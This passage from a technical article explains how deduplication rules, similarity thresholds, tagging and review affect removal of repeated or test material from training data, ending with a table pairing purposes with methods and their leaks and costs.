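This rule helps model quality but is a poor way to prevent verbatim recall. If the 62-character Arden sentence appeared in ten documents, the formula would keep seven copies. The other three would usually remain too, because the program doesn't delete stretches of text shorter than 100 characters.

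Removing test material from training data can also reduce a model's real ability. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examines a model that predicts how people would rate image captions. Some of its training examples also appeared in its test. Retrained without them, the model scored 0.6 to 1.2 points lower even on data without duplicates, probably because the removed examples included useful human ratings. The removal also eliminated a much larger false gain on the duplicated test examples, where the original model's lead grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points with more passes through the training data.

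A filter that keeps only one copy of each repeated paragraph can also damage the documents that remain. Harvard's collection contains John Galsworthy's play *The Pigeon* both in separate editions and in an anthology of three plays. The filter could leave the anthology with two plays, or reduce a separate edition to little more than a title page.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

The same cosine threshold can catch very different pairs depending on the embedding model, because models spread texts out differently. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a similarity of 0.8 corresponded to a human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another on the same sentence pairs. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that random pairs of questions averaged a similarity of 0.69 to 0.76 with the gte-base model and about 0 with MiniLM. The researchers used a threshold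 of 0.55 for MiniLM, which would have matched almost every pair with gte-base.

Developers can recalibrate a threshold for each embedding model. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* uses human-rated sentence pairs to convert each model's scores to a common scale, after which one threshold gives nearly the same precision with every model. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) needs no human ratings. It tries 200 thresholds, counts the pairs of program functions that pass each threshold and four other checks, and picks the highest threshold that gives the maximum count.

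The right threshold also depends on the texts. Xin's 0.95 rule had a precision of 82% on one group of collections and 21% on another, although the embedding model and the subject were the same. Li and colleagues found that even a similarity of 0.99 produced many false matches among technical web pages. A developer therefore needs some labelled pairs from the corpus being checked, though perhaps not many. *VL-Dedup* (2026), a method for finding duplicates among images with captions, needed labelled data from only 2 of 12 product categories to choose a nearly optimal value for one of its settings.

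Projects also differ on whether to use a looser threshold for test material. Reflection does so for its training tasks, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) does the opposite with cosine similarity when preparing data for a fact-checking model. It removes one of two similar training claims at 0.70, to make the training data more varied, but removes a training claim that is similar to a test item only at 0.90. Both projects also use word overlap, but a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.85 to a test claim could stay in the DECOMPOSERL data, while the same similarity to another training claim would be enough to remove it.

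Some thresholds come from earlier work that used a different measure. Roy Dipta and colleagues use a cosine threshold of 0.70 and cite Lee and colleagues for it, but that study compared wording, not embeddings. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which creates new versions of mathematics problems, removes similar ones at 0.85 and calls this a widely recognized cutoff for high precision. Two of the works it cites date from 2003 and 2011, before modern embedding models. In Xin's tests, which had a different purpose and may have used a different embedding model, a threshold of 0.85 had a precision of at most 28%.

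Jaccard thresholds have the same problem, because the score depends on n-gram length. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses five-character runs and a threshold of 0.8 on multilingual web text. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, defaults to three-character runs and uses a threshold of 0.85 in its sample settings. The "closed" and "shut" versions of the Arden sentence score 0.33 on five-word n-grams, 0.73 on five-character runs and 0.80 on three-character runs.

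*daVinci-Prover* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving model, uses a strict threshold that automatically removes only exact matches of at least a minimum length. The paper reports finding 29 of its 2,137 test problems (1.4%) in the training data. This count is a minimum because the rule doesn't catch reworded problems.

### Marking duplicates instead of deleting them

A developer who isn't sure whether to delete a passage can tag it and decide later. Lowry-Duda and colleagues did this with Harvard's books. They found 51 million groups of near-identical paragraphs and chose one paragraph to represent each group. The other paragraphs stay in their books, each with a tag that points to the representative. Users can filter out the tagged paragraphs to reduce repetition, or keep them if they need complete books. The researchers deleted only two groups, both versions of a library notice about overdue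 books, with about 40,000 copies between them.

The tags also make later removal easier, because a developer asked to delete one passage could use its tag to find the near-copies in other books. But the tags cover only small differences, such as scanning errors and changes in typography, and not paraphrases or translations. A model can also still learn a tagged passage if the developer leaves it in the training data.

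Another option is to give repeated text less weight in training. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method, SoftDedup, that gives a document less weight the more common its content is. That may suit a developer who wants to reduce repetition, but not one who has to remove a private letter.

Some projects have people review only the doubtful cases. VL-Dedup sets a record aside for review if the image and caption comparisons conflict. In a sample of 50 groups, that applied to 26 of 237 records, or 11%. daVinci-Prover also reserves approximate matches for manual review. This avoids many false removals, but the work grows with the corpus. If 11% of a million flagged records needed review, at a minute each, reviewing them would take more than 1,800 hours.

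### A method for each purpose

The next table gives a reasonable starting point for each purpose. The figures come from particular experiments and may not hold for other models or corpora.

| Purpose | Method | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent recitation of known passages | Delete text that shares a run of 20 tokens with them, and search separately for names and numbers | In one test, the retrained model still completed 8% of the passages, compared with 40% after exact deletion | About 0.6% of the corpus in that test |
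| Remove a single fact | Delete every sentence that names its subject | Texts that use another name, and facts that imply the deleted one | Harmless facts about the same subject |
| Keep a test's questions out of training | Search with embeddings, then use a judge | About 2% of the matches that the search finds, and all those it misses | About 1.5 GPU-hours per gigabyte with a large embedding model |
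| Make a test measure general ability | Also remove problems with the same solution method, or write a new kind of test | Practice problems that resemble no particular test question | Useful training problems, or the work of writing new tests |
| Remove hazardous knowledge | Filter by topic with a list of terms and a classifier, by token if possible | Passages in permitted documents, inferences from scattered facts, and later retraining | Roughly 5–9% of documents in one study, and some related harmless knowledge |
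| Remove examples from a finished model | Retrain without them and their variants, or unlearn them along with newly written paraphrases | Variants that nobody listed, and answers to differently worded questions | A new training run, or damage to similar examples |
| Avoid inheriting a behavioural trait | Generate the data with an unrelated base model, and test the finished model | Traits visible in the text, and traits that nobody tests for | Giving up the preferred source of data, and extra testing |
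| Reduce repetition | Hash, then use MinHash, then remove or mark repeated passages | Paraphrases, and at least one copy of everything | Text that would have been useful, and gaps in documents |
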